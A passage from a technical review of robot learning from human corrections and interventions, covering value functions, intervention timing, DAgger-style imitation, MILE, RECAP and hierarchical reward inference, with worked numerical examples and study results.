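where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (not the feature totals of earlier formulas) and σ says how noisy people's judgements are. Wang sets σ to 0.1. If a is worth 0.1 more than b, the probability is 0.84. A lead of 0.2 raises it to 0.98, and if V has the two the wrong way round by 0.1, it is only 0.16. Multiplying the probabilities of all the pairs shows how well V explains them. This has the same purpose as the Boltzmann-rational formula that Mehta and Losey use, and the two curves have nearly the same shape.

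V also depends on a goal, because its inputs include measurements such as how directly the arm is heading there. The same movement can score well if the goal is the left side of the table and poorly if it is the right. During training, the software is given the true goal of each correction and adjusts V to make the pairs more likely under that goal than under others. Given a new correction, it tries every candidate goal and favours those that best explain the person's behaviour. So besides the comparisons, Wang's value functions needed several hundred corrections whose goals the researchers already knew.

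A combined model uses two value functions. One learns from the falling-value pairs and represents when people step in, while the other learns from the point-by-point pairs and represents how they correct. The software trains them separately and averages their scores for each candidate goal.

### What the value functions could predict

The corrections came from an experiment in which 120 people watched a Kinova arm put coloured blocks into matching holes and could take hold of it at any time. Wang used the 876 corrections made during the first 90% of the robot's planned movement, because later ones leave too little of the plan to compare with the correction. These are about a quarter of the full dataset's 3,585 corrections, so the results apply to people who stepped in relatively early.

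Nobody can look up a person's true values, so Wang tested the models on two tasks with known answers. The models had to infer which place on the board the person was aiming for and predict how many seconds remained before the person would step in. The averages below come from the stage at which Wang chose the models' settings.

| Source of pairs | Error in inferring the goal (0 is perfect) | Error in forecasting the intervention |
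|---|---|---|
| Correction against plan, as wholes | 0.70 | 1.12 s |
| Correction against plan, point by point | 0.07 | 1.18 s |
| Falling value | 0.16 | 0.94 s |
| Peak and drop | 0.24 | 1.11 s |

The way people made corrections was most informative about where they wanted the block to go, and the lead-up to a correction was most informative about when they would act. In the final comparison, the combined model had the lowest error on goals and the second lowest on timing. It did not differ significantly from the best single model on either task, so its advantage is that it performs well on both.

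On both tasks, the simplest assumption, that the movement gets steadily worse before a correction, worked better than the more elaborate assumption that it peaks and then drops. Pairs of neighbouring steps also generally worked better than pairs of steps far apart. Wang takes this to mean that the timing of a correction is better evidence of recent changes than of how the person would rank the whole movement.

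The scores in the table come from neural networks. When Wang used a weighted sum of the same measurements instead, the error in inferring goals rose to between 1.6 and 2.6. This gives some reason to doubt methods that assume a weighted sum, but it doesn't test them directly, because Wang's measurements describe how the arm moves relative to a goal. A weighted sum of height and distance from a laptop might still fit people's preferences about a mug.

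The forecasts need a similar qualification, because the software made them only for movements that someone interrupted, and it was given the correct goal. The error of 0.94 seconds therefore measures how accurately it predicted when an intervention would happen, not whether one would. A robot in use would have to predict both without being given the goal.

One control does suggest that the lead-up carries information. When Wang shuffled the order of the values given to the forecaster, the error rose significantly for five of the six models. The exception was the model trained only on point-by-point comparisons after the intervention, which had learned nothing about the lead-up.

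Wang also tested the models on people whose corrections were not in the training data. The combined model did about as well as before on both tasks, while the baseline, adapted from *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), became significantly worse at inferring goals. The combined model's result is encouraging for robots that meet new users, because it shows that people correct a robot in similar enough ways for a model trained on some of them to work for others. But everyone in the experiment had the same instructions about which block belonged in which hole, so the test does not show that such a model would capture a new person's preferences.

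All these models also assume that the correction is better than the plan. Teegavarapu and colleagues had participants supervise simulated robots and found that the person's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70% of corrections. The researchers judged each action separately, and a correction may be worth making even if some of its steps are clumsy. Still, the figure is evidence against treating every point-by-point pair as reliable.

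The purpose of learning these values is to make a robot need fewer corrections. Wang did not use them to control a robot, and nobody yet knows whether doing so would reduce corrections.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use comparisons to train the robot's policy directly, without learning a reward. When a person steps in, the software predicts where the robot would have gone next and assumes that the person's action would have been better than the robot's at each of the next L predicted states.

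A small L teaches the robot little about the danger it was heading into, while a large L makes the software apply the person's action to situations it no longer suits. For example, a push to the left is correct just before the mug reaches the laptop but not after the mug has passed it. Cai and colleagues prove that the gap between the robot's performance and the person's depends on both kinds of error, so the best L is a compromise. In simulated driving and manipulation tasks, the method needed fewer demonstrations and less monitoring.

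### The moment of stepping in as a clue to the goal

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, an earlier paper from the same laboratory that used the full dataset, examined what prompts people to intervene. The researchers trained a model to predict, from seven measurements of the robot's motion, the probability that the person would have intervened by each moment. They then left out one measurement at a time to see whether the predictions got worse. They did this for four overlapping sets of corrections: those made before the robot had covered 70, 80, 90 or 100% of its path.

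| Measurement | Effect of leaving it out |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of the path | Worse in the 80, 90 and 100% sets |
| Heading, compared with a straight line to the goal | Worse in the 80 and 90% sets |
| Heading, compared with a smooth reference movement | Worse in the 80% set |
| Steadiness of the velocity | Worse in the 100% set |
| Distance from the reference movement | Little or none |
| Legibility (how early the movement makes its goal clear) | Little or none |
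| Distance to the goal | Better in the 70, 80 and 90% sets |

No single measurement made a drastic difference. The researchers suggest that people pay less attention to how far the robot still has to go than to whether it is moving as they expect. That is plausible, but removing a noisy input can also improve a model. The test shows which measurements help predict interventions, but people may have had other reasons for stepping in.

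A model that used all seven measurements predicted interventions better than one that used only path efficiency, which the researchers treated as the usual Boltzmann-rational account. This suggests that people care about more than efficiency, but their choices could still be Boltzmann-rational, because the same formula could use a richer reward.

The researchers then used the timing to infer the goal. For each candidate goal g, the software combines two pieces of evidence:

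P(g | when, where) ∝ P(when | g) × P(where | g)

At the start of a correction, "where" means the place the person grasps the arm and the direction they first move it. A small neural network uses these to predict where the person will let go, and the software compares the predicted place with each candidate goal.

Suppose a robot is carrying a mug to the right side of a table, but the person may want it on the left. The person grasps the arm early in the trip. The grasp and first movement are 1.5 times as likely if the person wants the mug on the left, which on its own gives that goal a probability of 0.60. Stepping in so early is four times as likely if the robot is going to the wrong side. Together, these make the left side six times as likely as the right, a probability of 0.86. The researchers used a more cautious version, which raises the timing term to the power 0.8 and the place term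 to the power 0.2. In this example, it gives a probability of 0.77.

In the 70, 80 and 90% sets, the timing and place of a correction together identified the goal better than either did alone. A robot could use this to start helping before the person has finished the correction. When the set included the latest corrections, adding the timing made the inference worse than using the place alone. Many people waited to grasp the arm until it was almost at a hole. By then, the place of the grasp was nearly enough to identify the goal, and little movement was left for the timing to explain.

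The researchers also tested whether timing could help the robot learn the goal more precisely, down to the exact positions from which a block would drop into its hole. They used the position where people let go of the arm, and timing added nothing. People usually let go very close to the right hole, so that position already contained almost all the information. The researchers expect timing to matter more when the end position reveals less about the goal, as in carrying a mug round a laptop, where the mug ends up in the same place whichever way it goes. They have not tested such a task.

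### When nobody steps in

If stepping in at step 5 is evidence about that step, then leaving the robot alone during steps 1 to 3 may be evidence about those steps too. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, treat the absence of an intervention as a sign that the robot's behaviour is good enough, without assuming that it is the best behaviour or even what the person would have done.

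Their software learns a cost for each action in each state, where a lower cost is better, and fits it to three rules:

- An action that the person let pass has a cost below a fixed threshold.
- The robot's last few actions before a takeover have costs above it.
- While the person is in control, the action they choose costs less than any alternative.

These rules only sort the moments before the takeover into acceptable and unacceptable, with the engineer deciding where the line falls, whereas the falling-value model ranks those moments against each other. If the software marks the last two of the mug's five steps as unacceptable, it sorts the trip correctly. If it marks only the last step, it records step 4 as acceptable, although the mug was already over the laptop and the person just needed a moment to react. If it marks all five, it also records the harmless start of the trip as unacceptable.

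Spencer and colleagues tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car. They marked the last 15 steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. This window matched how far ahead the car planned and was usually much longer than the driver's reaction time. They compared the method with HG-DAgger, which learns only from the stretches when the person is driving.

On a sharp right turn with the real car, HG-DAgger learned to avoid collisions from 223 samples of human driving, while the new method needed 311. But HG-DAgger's final driving was jerkier, with a jerkiness score of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human driver. Spencer and colleagues explain that the stretches of human driving were mostly sudden recoveries, and a car that learns only from recoveries learns to swerve. The new method also learned from the stretches that the person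 had let pass, which gave it examples of ordinary driving.

They also prove that, under their assumptions, yes-or-no signals such as emergency stop presses are enough for a robot to learn to avoid further stops. A single stop provides little evidence, but the periods between stops add much more if the software interprets the person's silence correctly.

That condition is demanding. The researchers told the human driver to intervene as consistently as possible, based on collisions and jerky steering. In a simulated racing game, an artificial expert often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike. Learning then plateaued because the software had recorded some bad moments as good and some good ones as bad. In another simulation, the car learned little from an expert that intervened too rarely. Spencer and colleagues note that the person has to stay alert throughout.

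People miss some robot failures even when they are trying to help. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, asked 60 people to supervise the same kind of block-placing robot and told them they would earn more if it succeeded. Participants still left about 11% of failures uncorrected when the robot usually failed and about 3% when it usually succeeded.

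The effect of a missed failure on the robot's learning depends on how often the robot fails. Suppose a person misses 11% of failures and never interrupts a success. If the robot fails half the time, about a tenth of uncorrected attempts are failures. If it fails nine times out of ten, about half are. The lack of a correction is therefore least reliable as a sign of success early on, when the robot is bad at the task and has the most to learn.

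A person may also see the problem and decide to wait. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), one participant reported waiting 10 to 20 seconds after a robot got stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself. Software that marked only the last second or two before an intervention as bad would have recorded most of that wait as approval.

Approval, inattention, patience and a slow reaction all look the same in the robot's data. How much harm this does depends on whether the software allows for lapses in attention and how it models them. Suppose a mug spends five time steps over a laptop and the person does nothing. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person minds. Someone who minds and is watching intervenes at each step with probability 0.9.

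| Assumption about attention | Probability that the person minds, after five silent steps |
|---|---|
| Always watching | 0.00001 |
| Watching half the time, independently at each step | 0.05 |
| Either watching throughout or not at all, equally likely | 0.33 |

The last two rows assume the same average attention. But someone who is reading at step 1 is probably still reading at step 2, so five silent steps may provide little more evidence than one. Software that treats each step as independent evidence will soon put the probability that the person approves close to 1. Someone who is watching but cannot reach the arm will be silent on every trip, so more data will only increase the robot's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

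## Corrections as actions to imitate

A robot can learn from a correction without inferring a reward. When someone moves the mug around the laptop, the software can record what the cameras showed and how the arm moved, then train the policy to make similar movements in similar scenes. This is behaviour cloning with corrections instead of full demonstrations.

If the robot imitates corrections directly, engineers don't have to list features in advance, measure them during the task or search for the trajectory with the highest reward. A policy that works directly from camera images can respond to an open laptop even if nobody defined a feature for it. The approach also suits vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers already train these models to imitate demonstrations, so corrections are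 more data of the same kind.

### Run, take over, retrain

A policy trained only on good demonstrations is fragile because a small error takes the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make a larger error. If the mug stays upright in every demonstration, the demonstrations don't show what to do once the mug starts to tip.

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell introduced in 2011, collects examples from the situations that the robot gets itself into:

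1. The robot attempts the task with its current policy.
2. An expert supplies the right actions for states that the robot reached.
3. The software adds these to all the earlier data.
4. It retrains the policy on the whole collection, and the robot tries again.

In the original DAgger, the robot carries out the expert's actions only some of the time. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) explain in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* that this gives the expert little feedback and may make their actions worse. HG-DAgger, the "human-gated" version from 2019, lets the expert decide when to take over and when to hand back control. Most later methods start from this version.

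*DreamVLA* (2026) compares DAgger with collecting more demonstrations, using a simulated humanoid robot and a software expert. After three rounds of DAgger, the success rate rose from 0 to 54% on one task and from 0 to 18% on another. A policy trained on the same number of trajectories, all ordinary demonstrations, stayed at 0% on both. On the two tasks where the robot already succeeded more than half the time, DAgger's advantage was only 6 and 12 percentage points.

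Results also depend on which parts of a corrected run the software keeps. In *Pixel-UMI* (2026), a robot learned to hang up a jacket and fold a box. After two rounds, its average progress through the two tasks rose from 7% to 80% when the software kept each corrected run whole, and to 70% when it kept only the interventions. This fits Spencer and colleagues' finding that their model car drove jerkily after learning only from recoveries. Each round also got the *Pixel-UMI* robot further into the task, so people could correct mistakes in stages it had not reached before.

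### Learning from when people step in

HG-DAgger discards the stretches when the person lets the robot carry on. MILE, the method of Korkmaz and Bıyık, uses them by modelling the decision to intervene. In the model, a person compares the action they would take with what they expect the robot to do, and steps in if their own action is enough of an improvement to be worth the effort:

P(step in | the person would choose a) = Φ(Q(a) − Q(expected) − c)

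Here Q(a) is the value of the person's action, Q(expected) is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The comparison uses expected actions because a person usually has to decide whether to intervene before seeing what the robot will do next.

Q in this formula measures future reward, but Korkmaz and Bıyık eliminate the reward by assuming that the person's own choices are Boltzmann-rational. The difference in value between two actions then equals the difference between their log-probabilities under the person's policy, so the whole model can use policies alone.

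Suppose the mug can go straight or take the detour, and c = 1. The model averages over the two actions the person might choose.

| Chance that the person would choose the detour | What they expect the robot to do | Chance that they step in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Go straight | 0.81 |
| 0.6 | Go straight | 0.23 |
| 0.9 | Take the detour | 0.14 |

If the person expects the robot to go straight and doesn't intervene, a strong preference for the detour becomes less plausible, and training moves the policy away from it. If they expect the robot to take the detour anyway, not intervening is compatible with a strong preference. The software trains two neural networks together, one for the policy and one for the person's expectations. Half of the training penalty depends on how well the two networks together predict when the person steps in, and half on how well the policy predicts what the person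 then does. After training, the robot uses only the policy.

MILE matched or beat five other ways of learning from interventions in four simulated tasks, but the simulated people intervened according to MILE's own model, which gave it an advantage. The test on a real arm is more convincing. A person with a game controller helped the robot fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole. The starting policy had been trained on 120 demonstrations but could not complete the task. After four rounds of three corrected attempts each, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, while the other imitation methods barely improved.

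Korkmaz and Bıyık also asked ten people aged 20 to 28 to supervise the arm. The participants were in control roughly 30 to 40% of the time. MILE was better than an ordinary neural network at predicting when they would intervene, and better than always guessing that they would not.

The model uses only the current state, so it cannot represent someone who sees a problem and waits to find out whether the robot recovers. It also assumes that the person can accurately predict what the robot will do. The participants had watched three attempts before they started, but at home, a robot that retrains overnight may behave differently the next morning, and a person who trusts it too much will stay silent when it needs correcting.

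### Corrections that come early or late

Predictive Preference Learning, a method by Cai and colleagues, applies a person's correction to predicted future states as well as the current one. Once a second, a screen also shows the person where the robot is predicted to go over the next second, so they can take over before it reaches a dangerous state.

The software trains the policy to copy the person's actions in the states where they had control. At the same time, it trains the policy to favour the person's action in each preference pair in the predicted states, using the policy's own probabilities as the scores.

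Five students with driving licences took part in the human experiments, which used a driving simulator. After 10,000 training steps, the car completed 76% of its test drives, compared with 46% for the best of six other interactive methods. People had to control the car for 2,900 of the training steps, compared with 4,900 with that other method. With Expert Intervention Learning, the method of Spencer and colleagues, the car completed 1% of its test drives.

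Software acted as the expert in the other tests. With the new method, a simulated arm learned to wipe marks off a surface with an 80% success rate after about 200 expert actions, while the best alternative reached 58% with 2,300. On a harder task, fitting a metal ring over a peg, the new method succeeded 51% of the time and the best alternative 35%, with nearly the same number of expert actions.

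Another driving test suggests that the preference pairs produced much of the gain. When Cai and colleagues removed them and kept only the copying, success fell from 81% to 42%. The method worked best with a reach of four steps, or 0.4 seconds. All the experiments were simulated, and the method assumes that the expert always knows and shows the best action.

People also intervene late, like the participant who waited for a stuck robot to free itself. If someone grabs the mug only when it is over the laptop, the policy gets an example of moving it away but not of avoiding the laptop in the first place. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated humanoid by training HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data from software experts that reacted early, moderately late or very late. The average reward was 4,165 with early interventions, 3,714 with moderate delays and 3,343 with long ones.

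Their remedy is to ask people afterwards how late they stepped in, on a four-point scale from "minor mistake" to "already crashed". The answers determine which stretches of behaviour the software can compare. If a distracted person stepped in only at a critical moment, the preceding stretch was probably worse than one that an attentive person let pass. The reverse comparison is unreliable, because a distracted person may have missed something bad. From these comparisons the software learns a penalty for each action, then trains the policy to copy the person and keep the penalty low.

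| Simulated driving task | Measure | New method | HG-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | Distance travelled | 928 | 510 |
| Motorway | Drives ending in a crash or off the road | 34% | 85% |
| Roundabout | Drives completed | 72% | 61% |
| Left turn at a junction | Drives completed | 51% | 52% |

The motorway result used more than 2,200 interventions. When the software used a preset estimate of each delay instead of the person's own answer, the distance fell to 706. A robot at home would therefore have to keep asking people how long they had delayed, which could become tiresome. The method is also only partly imitation, because it learns a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed.

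### Corrections in large robot models

In late 2025 and 2026, robot companies and research groups applied this loop to vision-language-action models. RECAP, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, combines corrections with the robot's own practice (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025, *π\*0.6*).

The robot attempts a task many times. People mark each attempt as a success or failure, and an expert sometimes takes over by remote control. A second model, called a value function, learns to predict how many steps remain until success, with a large penalty for failure. The software uses these predictions to label each recorded action as positive or negative, depending on whether it improved the predicted outcome enough. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is later put to work, the software always supplies the positive label, so the policy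 produces actions like those labeled positive in training.

Corrections always receive the positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts provide good corrections. This assumption is safer for trained operators than for people like the participants in Teegavarapu and colleagues' study, whose corrections were often no better than the robot's own actions.

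RECAP more than doubled successes per hour in making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot folded unfamiliar clothes in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

It is unclear how much of this came from corrections. In each round of training on box assembly, the robot learned from 600 attempts of its own and 360 with interventions. Its successes per hour dropped after the first round, but reached double the initial rate after the second. But in a test on T-shirts and shorts, successes per hour rose by 50% over two rounds without any corrections. Amin and colleagues use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone. They note that interrupting a robot is disruptive, and that even experts cannot correct it consistently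 or use corrections to improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

RECAP's reward depends only on success and speed. If carrying the mug over the laptop is quicker than going round it, that route earns a higher reward. The robot could learn that the person dislikes the route only from their corrections, or from an attempt that someone marked as a failure.

*Scaling Bimanual Household Manipulation from 1,500 hours of Demonstrations to On-Policy Corrections* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from the robotics company PrimeBot and its partners, gives clearer evidence about corrections. Over three rounds of corrections, a two-armed robot's success at folding clothes rose from 58% to 74%, 82% and 93%. The software directed more of the corrected attempts to the subtasks the robot was worst at. In another experiment, more demonstrations eventually stopped helping, with success at 84% after 120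 hours and 82% after 160. The two experiments started from different models, so they do not show how many hours of demonstrations would match an hour of corrections.

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), corrections to fleets of AgiBot robots raised average success across five tasks, including folding a T-shirt and arranging flowers, from 36% to 81%. On two of the harder tasks, adding more robots eventually stopped helping, and on a third it worsened results. The researchers suggest that people may have been unable to monitor so many robots closely enough. Further training on the robots' own successful attempts, without new corrections, raised the average to 97%, though people still had to label each attempt and reset the scene.

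On the fleet's three harder tasks, corrections to a single robot could leave the policy worse than before. The researchers think the policy may have fitted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. They tested every policy on robots that had supplied no training data. A home robot that stays in one kitchen with one person might not have this problem, and might even benefit from adapting so closely.

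Simply adding corrections to the data does not always work well. *DexHiL* (2026) tested a robot hand on pulling out a tissue and grasping a soft toy, with 20 attempts per task. A method that emphasised the moments just before failure and the recoveries after them succeeded 95% of the time with the tissue and 65% with the toy. A DAgger variant reached 80% with the tissue but only 20% with the toy, no better than a policy that learned without interventions (35%).

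### Should the robot learn a reward or a policy?

Proponents of reward learning argue that a learned reward carries over to new situations. Losey and colleagues' weight-update rule applies one correction at every table, whereas a policy that copies the correction may have learned only how to move at the first table. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* adds that a learned reward may carry over to a different robot, which would help someone whose robot needs replacing.

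Those who favour imitation reply that a wrong reward carries over too. Mehta and Losey's robot, for example, had no feature for the laptop and kept misreading pushes away from it. Training a policy on a flawed reward can also make its behaviour worse. In *CriticHack* (2026), a real arm acted on the wrong object in 8% of trials before training on a learned visual reward and in 24% afterwards. With a reward for completing the task instead, the rate after training was 10%. The visual reward did not come from corrections, but Zhu and colleagues saw a similar danger with one that did. When they learned the cost from comparisons alone, without also tying it to the expert's actions, the car crashed or left the road in 99% of motorway drives.

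A robot that copies corrections also makes errors, but they are more likely to be limited to situations similar to those that people corrected. Whether copying is safer than learning a reward depends on how often the robot meets new situations and how well the engineer can limit where a learned reward applies.

Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) tested both questions in *OopsieRecover*. In one of their examples, a robot hits a coffee machine while putting a mug down. A person takes over and describes the problem in words. An AI model that understands images and text then proposes a cost with a condition attached:

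cost = gate × (correction cost + λ × task cost)

The gate is 1 when the correction is relevant, for instance when the mug is about to reach the machine's tray, and 0 otherwise. The correction cost might penalise a mug that is too low, and the task cost keeps the robot from abandoning the task. The software checks against the recording that each proposal gives a higher cost before the intervention than during the correction, and the AI model revises any proposal that fails. The robot's main model stays unchanged. When the gate is 1, that model generates several possible movements and the software picks the one with the lowest predicted cost.

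The researchers used the same five to eight corrections per simulated task to retrain the main model with a version of HG-DAgger. Retraining improved success by 40% from the original starting positions, but not when the objects moved or the kitchen changed. The gated costs helped in all three settings. In a separate test with a coffee mug in unfamiliar layouts, they led to 84% success after eight corrections, while HG-DAgger reached 28% with at least as many. On a real robot, the arm completed an average of 61% of the task stages with the gated costs, compared with 35% with the next-best method.

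This is strong evidence that a robot can learn more from a few corrections by inferring costs from them than by copying the actions. It does not settle the dispute, because the method that learned costs also used the person's verbal explanations, the AI model's general knowledge and a way to predict the result of each movement, which in simulation was the simulator itself. The AI model's knowledge was not enough on its own, since a method that derived rewards from the task description without corrections did not generalise. Adding language to imitation was not enough either, since a method that used such a model to choose better actions for retraining generally did worse than HG-DAgger.

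A compromise is to learn how closely the robot should imitate the person's actions. *BEE* (2026) predicts both how a person would correct a movement and how consistent their corrections are in each direction. If people always lower the gripper to the same height but vary its sideways position, the policy stays close to that height and is free to improve the rest through trial and error. The method had an average success rate of 91%, compared with 58% and 42% for two other ways of improving a robot model by trial and error. Neither relied solely on reward learning or solely on imitation.

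A fair test would give both kinds of learner the same corrections from the same people, the same starting model, the same verbal explanations, the same computing budget and the same ability to predict movements. It would also test the reward learner both with a complete list of features and with important features missing. Bahety and colleagues held only the corrections and the starting model fixed.

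The test would also need a measure other than task success. Bahety and colleagues counted completed tasks and stages, as most studies of large robot models do. By that measure, a robot that carries a mug over the laptop still succeeds if the mug reaches the table.

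## Rewards divided by levels of a task

Learned weights, preference pairs and imitated actions mostly deal with how a robot moves from one moment to the next. People also think about a task in larger subtasks, such as fetching a mug, clearing a space and putting the mug down. Cundy and Filan include subtasks in their model of the person, because software that ignores them can misread why someone acted as they did. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) includes them in the robot's reward, with separate scores for choosing a subtask and carrying it out.

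An engineer could adopt either idea without the other, but a robot needs both to distinguish "you are bringing the wrong drink" from "you are bringing it the wrong way." Its model of the person must allow for objections to a whole subtask, and its reward must include a part that those objections can update.

### Subtasks as options

The usual formal version of a subtask is an option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh described in 1999. An option o has three parts:

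- an initiation set, which contains the states in which the option can start
- a policy π_o, which gives the action in each state while the option is running
- a termination function α_o(s), which gives the probability that the option ends when it reaches state s.

The option "fetch the mug" can start when the gripper is empty and the mug is within reach. Its policy moves the gripper to the handle and closes it. Its termination probability is 0 until the gripper holds the mug, then 1. Values in between suit subtasks with no clear end, such as wiping a table. If the probability is 0.1 at every step, the wiping lasts ten steps on average. A single action also counts as an option that always ends after one step, so the same formulas cover people who plan ahead and people who decide as they go.

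Whenever an option ends, a higher-level policy chooses the next one. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, combine ending and choosing into one probability for each step:

P(z | s, z′) = α_z′(s) × π(z | s) + (1 − α_z′(s)) × [z = z′]

Here z′ is the current option, z is the option at the next step, and π is the policy that chooses among options. The bracket equals 1 if z and z′ are the same option and 0 otherwise. Suppose wiping ends with probability 0.2, and the robot then chooses to wipe again with probability 0.5. The probability that it is wiping at the next step is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Chen and colleagues use this form to learn both levels of policy from demonstrations without marked boundaries between subtasks.

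### Inferring what people want when they plan in subtasks

Cundy and Filan give the example of someone crossing a city who may choose between walking and taking a taxi because both have worked before. Borrowing a friend's bicycle might be faster, but the person may never think of it. Software designed on the assumption that the person compared every option may wrongly infer that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

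A small invented example shows the size of the error. Someone carrying a plate from the kitchen can reach the table directly at a cost of 4, or through the hall at a cost of 6. They go through the hall. A flat model, meaning one without subtasks, assumes that the person weighed up both routes. If they care only about the cost, then with β = 1 the model gives the detour a probability of

exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−4)) ≈ 0.12

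If they like the hall enough to reduce the detour's penalty to 3, its probability is 0.73. The flat model therefore raises the probability that the person likes the hall from 0.5 to 0.86.

If the person always goes through the hall and never considered the direct route, they would have taken the detour whether or not they like the hall. The detour is then no evidence that they like it, and the probability that they do should stay at 0.5. Software that assigns a 50% chance to the person having considered the direct route would compute 0.61.

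Cundy and Filan's model is less extreme than this, because the person can always build a route from single steps, though they have to choose every step correctly. If they choose each step correctly with probability 0.7, they complete a four-step route only 24% of the time. A familiar route takes a single choice, so the model predicts that people will use familiar routes more often than cost alone would suggest.

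The person makes a Boltzmann-rational choice among the options available in each state. The reward of an option is the total reward the person can expect after choosing it, given that their later choices will also be imperfect.

An observer sees only the person's actions, not the options behind them. Two steps to the left could be two separate decisions or one decision to go to the cupboard. The software therefore adds up the probabilities of all the option sequences that could have produced the observed actions:

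P(actions | θ) = Σ P(actions | sequence) × P(sequence | θ)

The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its choices. Suppose that, under one candidate reward, the person chooses "go to the cupboard" with probability 0.6 and a single step left with probability 0.2. After that step, they take another with probability 0.3 or choose "go to the cupboard" for the rest of the way with probability 0.5.

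| Option sequence behind two steps left | Probability |
|---|---|
| Go to the cupboard | 0.60 |
| Step left, step left | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 |
| Step left, go to the cupboard | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 |
| Total | 0.76 |

The software repeats this for every candidate reward and applies Bayes' rule to the totals. The same reasoning could apply to corrections, although Cundy and Filan studied only people acting on their own. Someone who dislikes the robot's path may pull the arm back to the counter and start again, because that is how they always do the task. A flat model could treat the return to the counter as a goal in itself.

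### Simulated taxi drivers and real Wikipedia players

Cundy and Filan tested the method on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. Each move carries a penalty of 1 point, and delivering the passenger earns 20. Up to five squares have no penalty for entering, perhaps because the driver likes those streets, and the software has to work out which ones from about 6.7 million possibilities. The driver has useful but imperfect habits, such as driving to a square next to a landmark and going on from there.

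When the software was given the driver's options, it continued to assign a high probability to the true reward as it processed more trips. More trips made the flat model worse, because it assigned the true reward less and less probability.

In a harder test, the software also had to infer the options. It assumed that the driver had up to three, each leading to one of 16 squares near the landmarks, so there were about 700 possible sets of options. After five trips, the software gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, while the flat model gave it less than 0.03. The difference is large, but the simulated driver chose by the same rule that the software assumed, and these probabilities are for software that used the correct β.

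The other test used real people playing Wikispeedia, an online game in which players try to get from one Wikipedia article to another by clicking links. The software had to predict a player's target from the links clicked so far, choosing between the true target and a random article the same number of clicks away. Its options were routes to the most popular articles, such as those on the United States and Europe, and it fitted the players' behaviour best with about 150 of them. Including the options raised average accuracy from 62% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

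The improvement is much smaller than in the taxi test, which is normal when people rather than a model produce the data. The hierarchical method did about as well as an earlier method that compared the articles' text, but worse than one that used features designed by hand for the game. The game also tested only whether software could infer where people were going, not how they liked to get there.

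The main practical problem is the amount of computation, because Cundy and Filan's procedure lists every option sequence that fits the observed actions. If a person had an option for every stretch of a route, there would be 512 ways to divide a ten-step path into subtasks and 524,288 ways to divide a twenty-step path. Cundy and Filan left out Wikispeedia paths longer than 20 steps for this reason, though these were fewer than 0.3% of the games.

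When the options are known, a program could avoid the list by adding up the probabilities one step at a time, because each choice in the model depends only on the current state. Unknown options are harder to handle because any fixed policy could be part of an option, and the taxi world, with 500 states and six actions, allows 6⁵⁰⁰ of them. Cundy and Filan made the search manageable by allowing only short trips to a few squares, and they say that their method would not scale to the 150 options in the Wikipedia game. A robot working in a kitchen would face far more states than there are in either the taxi world or the Wikipedia game.

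### When the software lists the wrong choices

A person who never considers the direct route is one case of a broader problem, in which the robot is wrong about the options a person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) examines this problem. In its example, a shopper notices only the expensive peanuts in the flashy packet and buys them. A robot that assumes the shopper also saw the cheaper, larger packet wrongly infers that they like flashy packaging and paying more.

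They also simulated a person showing a robot how to cross a grid with lava in it. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The software also counted a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal among the person's options. It therefore inferred the wrong reward, and the robot earned 0.67 less than it would have with the right list of options, where reaching the goal was worth 2. A robot could make a similar error at the table, where a person might take for granted that the drink has to arrive while the software treats arriving as optional.

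When Freedman and colleagues drew the two lists at random, the median loss was zero, so a wrong list often did no harm. The largest losses occurred when the best choice was on the software's list but not the person's, and the person's list contained something the software's did not. In the worst cases, the software inferred nearly the opposite of the truth.

The plate example meets the first condition, since the direct route is best and the person never thought of it. Both conditions would hold if the person also considered leaving the plate on the sideboard and the software lacked that option. Adding options to the model of the person can therefore help or hurt, depending on whether the person uses them.

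### Sharing one set of weights between levels

A robot's reward can have levels even if its model of the person does not. In an early example from 2007, *Hierarchical Apprenticeship Learning, with Application to Quadruped Locomotion*, Kolter, Abbeel and Ng divided the problem of moving a four-legged robot across rough ground into planning a path for the body and choosing footsteps along it. Even an expert would struggle to demonstrate every footstep of a good crossing, but could much more easily sketch a path for the body or point out the best next footstep from a particular position.

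Their reward has one set of weights w for the features of a detailed, low-level state. The reward of a high-level state is the average over the N low-level states that it covers:

R(high-level state) = (1/N) × Σ w · φ(low-level state)

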